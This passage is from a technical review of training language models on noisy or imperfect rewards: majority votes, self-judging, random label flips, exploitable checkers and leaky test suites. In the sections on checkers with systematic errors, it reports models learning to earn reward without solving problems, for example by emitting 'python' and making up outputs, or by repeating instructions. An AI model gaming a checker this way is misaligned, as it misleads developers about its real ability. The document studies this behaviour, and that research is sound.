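| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The 12-billion-parameter model came within a point of the true-answer result, but the comparison favors the internal method because the true-answer run did not include revision. Without revision, the gap was 2.5 points.

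How well each model judged solutions helps to explain these results. Given 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.10. The smallest model accepted 16 and 15, for a $J$ of 0.02. With so few solutions, these starting values are hard to distinguish from zero, but their order fits Rad's threshold. One round of training on imperfect verdicts improved later verdicts, raising $J$ to 0.44 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for the smallest.

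Further rounds of self-judging helped less, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.7% to 43.3% in the second round and to 44.1% in the third. When the second round used true answers instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. Over the three rounds of self-judging, the share of puzzles that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, so self-judging mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

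### Votes backed by executed code

A vote can also include some outside evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution's vote counts for more. Suppose the programs confirm only the two correct solutions in the earlier example, where four of the eight samples gave 12 and two gave the correct answer, 15. If a confirmed vote counts three times, 15 wins by six votes to four.

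As with model-written tests, the program can repeat a misreading of the question and confirm the wrong answer. The check is therefore best at catching arithmetic slips and other errors that redoing the calculation would reveal.

The method improved average accuracy over plain voting by 1.5 to 2.9 points for all five models tested. The largest gain on a single test set was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the same model gained 2 points on the hardest problems and 0.2 points on the easiest, where plain voting already reached 95%. The main comparison does not include a run trained on true answers, so it does not show how much the programs narrow the gap between training on votes and training on true answers.

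### Gains that random rewards can also produce

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which makes the early gains hard to interpret. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some Qwen models get better at mathematics tests even when their rewards are random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something else in training, which may make the model use skills from pretraining more often.

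Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 72.4% of the MATH-500 competition problems but only 27.8% of the much easier GSM8K problems. It probably failed many GSM8K problems because its answers were not in the format the scoring program expected. Every reward in Zhang and colleagues' comparison raised the GSM8K score above 80%, so this test is weak evidence of which reward identifies correct answers best.

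The confound therefore weakens any claim based on a Qwen model's gain over its untrained version, including the high scores relative to the original majority vote and especially the gains from 32 problems with wrong labels. It also weakens the evidence from the early match between votes and true answers, since much of the initial improvement in both runs may come from the same general effect. A third run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement this effect explains, but the main comparisons by Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues had only the other two runs.

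Accuracy later falls in the run trained on votes but not in the run trained on true answers. Both runs start from the same model and use the same problems, so a benefit they share cannot explain the difference. The collapse is also not specific to Qwen. In He and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 under voting, and a fine-tuned version improved briefly before it collapsed too.

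The logic-puzzle results also hold up well, because true answers beat the model's own verdicts for three sizes of Gemma as well as for Qwen. The evidence for tool-checked votes is weaker but does not depend on Qwen either. Average accuracy rose from 21.5% to 23.5% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 35.4% to 38.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one, though the second gain is only slightly larger than the 2.5-point standard deviation reported for plain voting.

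## Measurements of whether wrong votes add up or cancel

Early in training, models that learn from their own votes improve almost as fast as models that learn from true answers, even though many of the votes are wrong. Theory that treats each problem separately does not explain this, because on a single problem a wrong majority only grows stronger. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang look for the explanation in how a training step combines many problems. The key quantity is error coherence, the degree to which wrong rewards on different problems push the model's parameters in the same direction.

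### How one update combines many problems

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters. It gives the direction of change in the parameters that raises an answer's probability fastest. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. The cosine compares the directions of two such arrows and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

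In a GRPO step, each problem $i$ contributes an arrow $g_i$, the sum of its samples' gradients weighted by their advantages. The step follows the total, $U=\sum_i g_i$. When the vote on a problem is correct, its arrow is the same as with the true answer, so

$$U_{\text{vote}}-U_{\text{true}}=\sum_{i:\ \text{vote wrong}}\big(g_i^{\text{vote}}-g_i^{\text{true}}\big).$$

All problems share the same parameters, so a step along one problem's gradient also changes the answers to the others. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient did. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient therefore accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output.

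The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems on which the vote was wrong but at least one sample was correct. By a first-order estimate, the vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other problems in the batch, which helped about as much as they would have with true answers in place of the votes.

According to *CoRE* (2026), lucky hits preserve part of the training signal when the vote is wrong, but they would not produce this result on their own. In the earlier example, four of eight samples gave the wrong answer, 12, and two gave the correct answer, 15. With the group's average reward subtracted, the answer key gives each correct sample +0.75 and every other sample −0.25, while the vote gives each sample that answered 12 +0.5 and every other sample −0.5. Multiplying each sample's two values and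 adding the products gives −1, so the two sets of rewards disagree overall on this problem.

### When errors cancel and when they leave a floor

A hundred arrows of length 1 that all point the same way add up to an arrow of length 100. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the sum has a length of about 10. To apply this to votes, write the vote-based update as

$$U_{\text{vote}}=a\,U_{\text{true}}+E_\perp,$$

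where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to $U_{\text{true}}$. A value of $a$ between 0 and 1 shortens the useful part of the step, while $E_\perp$ turns the step away from the true direction. If $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $U_{\text{true}}$, the cosine between the two updates is $a/\sqrt{a^2+R^2}$. The main proposition of Wilson and colleagues is

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

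- $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong vote.
- $s_g$ is the typical length of a problem's true-answer gradient, and $s_e$ is the typical length of the sideways error from a wrong vote.
- $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between the true-answer gradients of different problems, and $\rho_e$ is the same for the errors. Zero means that they share no direction on average.

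If $\rho_e=0$, only the denominator grows with batch size, so $R$ shrinks towards zero no matter how many votes are wrong. If $\rho_e>0$, the numerator grows too, and $R$ levels off at $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

Suppose 40% of the votes are wrong, the errors have the same length as the true-answer gradients, $\rho_g=0.02$, and $a=1$. The table compares unrelated errors with errors that are as well aligned as the signal.

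| Problems per batch | $R$ if $\rho_e=0$ | Cosine | $R$ if $\rho_e=0.02$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Random mistakes in an answer key are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each reward flips independently with probability $q$ below one half, the average update is $(1-2q)\,U_{\text{true}}$, which points in the same direction as $U_{\text{true}}$ but is shorter. The factor $1-2q$ is Rad's $J$, because such a check accepts a fraction $1-q$ of correct answers and a fraction $q$ of wrong ones.

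The proposition follows from the algebra of vector sums, but whether votes are safe to train on depends on how large $\rho_e$ is in real models.

### Measured directions on five models

Wilson and colleagues saved a compressed gradient for every sample, so they could compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same samples. Even two true-answer updates differ noticeably if they come from different problems, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. To correct for this, they split the problems into random halves and calculated three cosines:

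- $X$, between the vote update on one half and the true-answer update on the other
- $Y$, between the true-answer updates on the two halves
- $Z$, between the vote updates on the two halves

The corrected cosine, $X/\sqrt{YZ}$, estimates what the cosine similarity between the two kinds of update would be with unlimited problems. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it is $0.360/\sqrt{0.371\times0.352}$, or about 1.

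| Model before training | True against true ($Y$) | Vote against true ($X$) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

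A true cosine cannot exceed 1, so the values above 1 reflect sampling error. The intervals are consistent with an angle between the two directions of about 9 degrees for the smallest Qwen model and about 23 degrees for the smaller Llama model.

Alignment measurements support the explanation. On Qwen3-4B-Base, $\rho_g$ was 0.022 for problems with a correct vote and 0.007 for those with a wrong vote. The alignment of the vote errors was below 0.0005 in both groups, about the same as for a random reward.

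The corrected cosine describes a long-run average, and actual updates agree less. On the first batch, the cosine between the two updates was 0.927, an angle of 22 degrees. This comparison also leaves out 92 of the 256 problems, because all their samples had the same true reward and so gave no true-answer gradient. The paper's counts imply that in nearly all of these, no sample was correct, so any answer that won the vote was wrong. Including them hardly changed the corrected cosine (0.985) but raised $R$ from 0.43 to 0.75.

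Some of the agreement may also have little to do with mathematics. At the start of training, about a third of the samples from Qwen3-4B-Base had no final answer that the scoring program could read. These samples score zero under both the answer key and the vote, so training with either one pushes the model to finish with a readable answer. This could also help explain why the model improved when He and colleagues trained it on 32 problems where hardly any votes were correct.

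### The same error rate with different structure

To test whether the pattern of errors matters apart from their number, Wilson and colleagues compared several rewards on the same samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one condition, they flipped true rewards at random. In another, they flipped about the same share by marking the longest correct samples wrong and the shortest wrong samples correct. This rule favours short answers on every problem, so its errors all push the model in the same direction.

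| Reward | Wrong rewards | Error alignment | Corrected cosine with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 0.001 | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 0.000 | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.048 | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | 0.042 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.006 | 0.961 |
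| Learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.054 | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Not applicable | 0.049 | 0.902 |

At a 20% error rate, random flips left the update's direction intact, while flips by length cut the cosine to 0.287. At about 31%, the length rule turned the update slightly against the true direction. Errors that shared a direction distorted the update more at a 10% rate than errors without one did at 30%. The same contrast appeared on the other four models. The length rule is an artificial and harsh case, but it shows why a low error rate doesn't guarantee a good update.

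Error alignment alone does not determine how the rewards rank, though. The reward model's errors were the most closely aligned in the table, yet its cosine was 0.982. This is consistent with the proposition, because the size of the errors also matters, and errors along the true direction change only the length of the step. Rewarding whatever answer one random sample gave still produced a cosine of 0.961, so a cosine slightly below 1 is weak evidence that a reward identifies correct answers well.

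Self-certainty was much less consistent across models. Its cosine was 0.95 on Qwen3-4B-Base but 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B, where adjusting for response length raised it to 0.96. On the two Llama models, the length-adjusted cosine was below 0.8.

Training can also be unstable when its direction is correct on average. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped at random.

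### From matching updates to different models

Wilson and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with votes and one with true answers. Each step used 256 problems with 16 samples each. In the vote-trained copy, the corrected cosine was still 1.000 at step 20. At step 10 the updates were too noisy to estimate it reliably, and the uncorrected cosine on that batch was only 0.81. Wilson and colleagues do not explain this dip, which also appeared in a second run.

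The two copies matched closely at step 20 but had learned different amounts. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 0.747 before training to 0.772 after training on votes and 0.845 after training on true answers. Single-sample accuracy differed much less, rising 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Training on votes thus produced about 90% of the single-sample gain from true answers but only about a quarter of the majority-vote gain, which is close to what would be expected from sharpening.

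Training on votes corrected some answers that the theory of single problems predicts would stay wrong. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, only one of which was also a training problem. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on 3 of the other 68. Comparing two halves of the trained model's samples suggests that chance alone would correct about 7% of wrong majorities, compared with the 20% observed. The counts are small, so this difference is only borderline evidence.

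Larger batches do not seem to close the gap between the two copies. With 512 problems per step, the copy trained on votes still scored lower on the hardest problems at step 10 than the copy trained on true answers (0.545 versus 0.582), although the difference was within sampling error. If wrong votes already cancel in a batch of 256, the gap must build up in some other way.

Errors from successive steps may add up. Let $E_t$ be the difference between the two updates at step $t$. If the $E_t$ are unrelated, their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. If they share a direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps.

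Over steps 3 to 11, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-answer gradients. The length of the summed error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594. Randomly reversing each error gave an exponent of 0.540, with an interval of 0.522 to 0.576. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

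Nine steps are too few for such a weak shared component to matter much. If the alignment stayed at 0.030 and the errors kept a similar length, the shared part of the accumulated error would exceed the unshared part after about 33 steps. Even then, the measured values imply that the accumulated error would level off at roughly 7% to 18% of the accumulated signal. A steady error of that size would not by itself explain a collapse, which would require the errors to become more aligned or the signal from correct votes to fade.

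### Errors that become aligned later

Twenty steps cover 5,120 of the 29,000 training problems, so the model never saw a problem twice. In the longer runs described earlier, collapse often came only after hundreds of steps. Wilson's training results come from a single Qwen model, and the comparison at step 20 includes only one vote-trained run because the second saved checkpoints only up to step 12. By step 20, the gap between the vote reward and true accuracy had grown from 0.09 to 0.15 in the vote-trained copy, while it stayed near 0.10 in the other. The randomness of the vote-trained copy's output rose sharply after step 15, a period Wilson does not analyse.

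A longer run produced almost fully aligned errors. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on votes until it answered "1" to nearly every problem. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is also the share of problems whose answer is 1. Once "1" wins most votes, each wrong vote rewards the same few answer tokens, so the errors reinforce each other across problems. To prevent this, they blocked the gradient from the answer tokens and replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the samples. Training then stayed stable, which fits this explanation, although the new reward may also have helped.

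Wang, Lu and colleagues (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026) tested more directly whether wrong votes cause the later decline. When they trained three Qwen3 models on votes, accuracy improved at first and then fell quickly. When they used the answer key to remove the problems with wrong votes, training stayed stable. Wrong votes can therefore be nearly harmless in one early update and still cause a whole run to collapse.

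Ding's model suggests how both can be true. Larger batches reduce the random noise that starts a shift towards a common answer, but the remaining shift still grows exponentially at first. The critical number of training problems therefore grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. Hwang and colleagues observed a related effect when questions shared parameters. Questions that settled early kept pushing the others towards their own winning answers.

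The shared direction does not have to be towards a single answer. In Ding's small network, a bonus for giving the two possible answers equally often stopped the network from collapsing onto one of them. But it then settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

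## Experiments that put errors into a perfect checker

Wrong rewards that look harmless in a single update can still ruin a long training run, so researchers also measure their effects over full runs. They start with a checker known to be correct, such as the answer key to a set of arithmetic problems, and add errors of a chosen kind. They train the model on the altered verdicts and use the original checker to measure the model's true score. If the reward rises but the true score does not, the model has learned to earn rewards without solving the problems.

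When two runs differ only in the added errors, those errors are the likely cause of any large difference in the outcome. Such experiments cannot show how common the errors are in practice, because the researchers choose them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* distinguishes injected errors from those already present in a test suite that developers use.

### Random errors

Random errors flip the checker's verdicts by chance, regardless of what else the output contains. Rad and colleagues predict that these errors slow training but do not change its final result, as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one ($J>0$).

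Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, each with three tests. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and with a fixed probability the researchers reversed every test result in the group. The table shows the average test score on 90 other problems late in training, over three to six runs per setting.

| Share of groups reversed | Score | Change from clean training (points) |
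|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 |
| 50% | 35.5% | −53.5 |

The small losses are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. The average update therefore shrinks but keeps its direction, as it does with independent flips. At 30% noise, the average update is still 40% of its noise-free size.

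Errors that varied within a group did more harm than errors that reversed the whole group. With 10% noise, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, compared with 90.0% for clean training. Reversing results separately for each program gave 86.4%, and flipping individual test results separately gave 85.4%, though each of these two figures comes from only two runs. Separate flips can give equally correct programs different rewards. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves their rewards equal and causes no update, but marking just one program wrong by chance gives it an advantage of about −3.9. At 10% noise, about 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one such mistake. The mistakes favour no particular program on average, but they make each update noisier.

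Part of the improvement under noise may come from formatting. Programs outside a code block received a penalty that the noise did not affect. Even at 50% noise, where the test results carry no information, the best score averaged 60%, up from 49% before training.

### More samples and corrected rewards

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* that more computation does not fully make up for random errors in the checker. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with 36 combinations of error rates and 8, 16 or 32 samples per problem.

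The results support the narrower claim that more samples can make up for some checker errors. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a formula fitted to the results predicts that accuracy falls by about 1 point when 30% of all verdicts are wrong and by 18 points when 40% are. Going from 8 to 32 samples adds about 7 points, which would offset the first loss but not the second. In further runs, this model did better with 30% noise and 64 samples than with no noise and four samples. The formula is a crude fit, since it implies that 20% noise improves accuracy by 7 points.

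Mitsuhashi's other conclusion, that false negatives do more harm than false positives, is doubtful. The fitted effects of the two errors are nearly equal for the larger model, and false positives do more harm for the smaller one. Each setting had only one run. Plesner and colleagues' runs with unequal error rates cannot show which error is more harmful either, because swapping the two rates in their design leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged.

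A KL penalty towards the starting model can make the gap permanent, as in Rad's analysis. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, showing that training multiplies the initial odds of success on a problem by $e^{J/(\beta\sigma)}$, where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Noise reduces this factor, but it lowers the final success rate substantially only if $\beta$ is large. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$, for which the formula gives a factor of at least $e^{80}$ at 30% noise. The final success rate would be almost 100% with or without noise, so the penalty probably explains little of their gap.

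El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction. If the check accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{r-f}{J},$$

which equals the true reward on average. In GRPO this has no effect, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any such rescaling. They therefore use a different divisor or Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the average.

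In Dr. GRPO, the correction divides every advantage by $J$. This restores the average size of the update but does not identify which verdicts are wrong, so it works like a larger training step. That may be why Llama-3.2-1B did better with light noise and the correction (71.0%) than with clean rewards and no correction (65.7%). El Mansouri instead attributes the result to the correction acting as a form of regularisation.

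Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The first uses the checker's false positive and false negative rates to remove the bias from the reward. The second reweights the terms of the update and needs only the false negative rate, which a small language model can estimate by rechecking rejected answers. Both did better than uncorrected training, and the second stayed stable under heavier noise. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai's correction, too, as effectively a change in the learning rate.

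### Why the random-noise results disagree

The table compares losses at the end of training, measured against the same model trained on clean rewards. The figures for Mitsuhashi's study come from the fitted formula.

| Study | Model | Errors | $J$ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups reversed | 0.4 | 2 |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.4 | 1 |
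| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% of verdicts flipped | 0.2 | 18 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 30% of wrong answers accepted, 40% of correct ones rejected | 0.3 | 27 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Same | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50% of correct answers rejected | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Egashira and colleagues | OLMo3-7B | Same | 0.5 | 13.5 |

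None of these results refutes Rad's prediction, which is about unlimited training. An experiment that stops after a fixed number of steps can't show whether a model that is behind would eventually catch up, and adding samples per problem is not the same as adding steps. Mitsuhashi's learning curves show that models trained with more noise take considerably more steps to approach their final accuracy.

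The effect also depends on the model. The same errors lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 27 points but barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to pretraining. In its experiments, which include noisy rewards, further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning more like a Qwen model. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation here, because the Qwen model was harmed more in El Mansouri's runs. Another factor is how much a model gains from clean training, since errors can remove little improvement if there was little to begin with.

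Random noise can therefore hurt a developer with a fixed budget even if it only delays training. The prediction that random noise never changes where training ends up remains largely untested.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Training can teach a model to trigger or avoid a checker's systematic errors, because they depend on what the model writes, but no change in the model's behaviour makes a random error more likely to be in its favour. Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors in checking sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose exact answers a program can compute.

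They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four samples each, so the true score and both error rates always came from problems the model had not seen before. Each altered checker added one rule to the correct one. Egashira and colleagues sorted the results into three outcomes:

- Delay: the true score lags behind clean training but eventually comes close to it.
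- Plateau: the true score improves, then levels off well below clean training.
- Collapse: the true score falls during training, often to almost zero.

The table gives single-sample accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Rule added to the correct checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accept half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
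| Reject half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Reject answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Reject answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
| Accept answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accept any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accept any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

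The "delay" label understates the harm in some of the OLMo runs, which ended 9 to 14 points below clean training. The plateaus may also overstate how much the models learned. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% of the problems at the training temperature but 53.3% at a lower one, so part of its gain in those runs may come from sampling less randomly.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected answers with the formula marker, the model stopped using it and then learned from correct verdicts. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words. A model cannot avoid these errors if the checker rejects every answer to a certain type of problem, so its performance on those problems can at best plateau.

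Accepting near-correct answers caused a plateau because answers within the accepted range earned no extra reward for being more accurate. For a correct answer of 79.637, the 10% rule accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6. By about step 50, nearly every sample earned the reward, so there were almost no reward differences within groups to learn from.

The two keywords had different effects because the model worked differently when it used each one. After opening with "Certainly", it did the arithmetic as usual, mostly correctly. When it used "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 for the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637.

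These outcomes were similar across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they changed more with a different kind of starting model. An instruction-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python", so that rule had no effect on it. The same model collapsed in most settings when the checker accepted near-correct answers, perhaps because it could already produce them at the start.

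### Conditional advantage

To predict which patterns do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$ as

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern, and $A^*$ is the advantage each output would get from the correct checker. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. $C$ is then +1 if only the two correct answers contain the pattern, and 0 if one correct and one wrong answer contain it.

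They tested the idea on three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's outputs. For each of about 60 phrases, they trained a separate model with a checker that accepted any output containing the phrase. Four examples show the main pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True score after training | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
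| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Correct steps worded to include the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Correct steps worded to include the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeating the instructions without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct answers without the phrase |

A phrase that tends to accompany correct work usually leads to a plateau, even if it is fairly rare at first. One that tends to accompany mistakes leads to collapse if it is common but usually disappears if it is rare.

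The last case fits the earlier theory of wrong answers that always pass, in which the behaviour that starts out more common takes over. But initial frequency can't be the only factor, because "reason step by" took over even though it started out slightly less common than correct answers, which the model initially gave about 16% of the time. This may be because the same phrase works on every problem, while each sum needs its own answer.

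The checker's initial error rate does not explain why these runs ended differently. The phrases "To the result" and "reason step by" appeared about equally often, so the two checkers began with similar false positive rates and a $J$ above 0.8, but one run ended at 68% and the other at 2%.

A comparison using numerical errors supports the same point. A checker that accepted near-correct answers on only one side of the true value started with fewer false positives than one that accepted them on both sides, yet training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo. A model that makes small errors gets the most answers accepted when they center on the middle of the accepted range. In a two-sided range, the middle is the correct value, but a one-sided range has the correct value at its edge, so answers shifted into the range are more likely to be accepted.

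Conditional advantage explains more than the error rate does, but it is hard to use as a warning. Calculating it requires correct verdicts and a list of suspect patterns, and a developer who had both could repair the checker instead. The experiment also covered a narrow range of frequencies, with one run per phrase.

### Patterns that earn the reward only sometimes

In the main experiments, the pattern was always rewarded, but Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting it only some of the time. When wrong outputs containing "python" passed 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen run began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100 and ended below clean training. At 50%, neither model learned to exploit the keyword, and results were close to clean training. The plateaus caused by "Certainly" and by near-correct answers also improved as the acceptance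 rate fell.

An inconsistent checker can do less damage than one that makes the same mistake every time, because correct answers receive more reward on average, as in the earlier example of a wrong answer that passes 90% of the time. The model must still produce enough correct answers for this difference to affect training.

Occasional use of the correct checker can also help. In the plateau cases, using it once every ten steps was mostly enough to make the plateau temporary. The models usually kept the rewarded pattern and combined it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the only remaining training signal came from the correct checker. With "python", using the correct checker for one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while using it for one in two prevented it.

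## Training against real checkers that contain errors

Real checkers make different kinds of errors. A test suite accepts particular wrong programs on particular tasks, while a language model used as a checker may have one weakness that applies to every problem. Researchers measure the effect of these errors by training copies of a model with weaker and stronger checkers, then scoring the copies on problems left out of training.

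### Original and added tests for the same tasks

The July 2026 MBPP training experiment on leaky test suites is the most tightly controlled comparison of this kind. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks. In five runs of 400 steps, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, while five matching runs used about 105 added tests per task.

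The researcher preregistered the main comparison, fixing the measure and the margin before any training results existed, so its result is confirmatory. Findings from analyses chosen later are exploratory and can more easily arise by chance.

The main test used 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks, all scored with added tests. After 400 steps, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the original tests. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5. During training, 8.37 percentage points more of the programs earned reward under the original tests than under the added tests. The weaker tests therefore made the model look much better on its training tasks but did little harm to its performance on new ones.

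The bound is less reassuring because the models learned so little. Both versions gained only about 2 points over the untrained model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the improvement. The reported counts imply that each run produced about 6,400 programs, or roughly three passes through the 250 tasks. The result therefore applies to short training with small gains.

About 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests failed an added test. The researcher examined all 2,821 of these programs because the added tests contain errors too. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters. Its reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 added tests have the wrong expected value, such as 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa".

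The audit excluded failures caused by faulty tests, invalid inputs, time limits and conventions missing from the task. That left 1,342 programs, or 47.57% (95% interval 36% to 61%), that were verifiably wrong. Earlier versions of the exclusion rules had given 68.84% and 59.91%. By the final count, about 7% of all rewarded programs were verifiably wrong.

### Errors the model already made

The share of false positives among the model's rewarded programs showed no clear rise during training, though it should have risen if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

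The researcher also compared trained and untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent false rewards. The researcher sampled new programs from the study's three untrained models and, as with the programs from training, kept only those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. On nine of the tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the false positives from training. Combining the models in two other ways changed that count to seven and ten. The weak tests mostly selected mistakes that the models already made before training.

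GRPO could reinforce these mistakes. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong code received positive advantage.

These findings about the mechanism are exploratory, but a preregistered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps for two other models and again found no growth in false positives. The evidence is stronger for the DeepSeek model than for the Llama model, where the test had roughly a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the full run.

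The errors existed before training, so an audit could predict where false rewards would appear. The researcher sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both test suites on them. A task's leakiness score was the share of programs that failed the added tests, among those that passed the original ones. The table compares the main experiment with its two replications, whose success criteria the researcher had also fixed in advance.

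| Finding | Status | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and false rewards | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on leaky tasks (points) | Confirmatory | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False positives verified as wrong code | Exploratory | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Held-out gain from stronger tests on leaky tasks (points) | Exploratory | +1.6 | −1.4 | Positive but uncertain |

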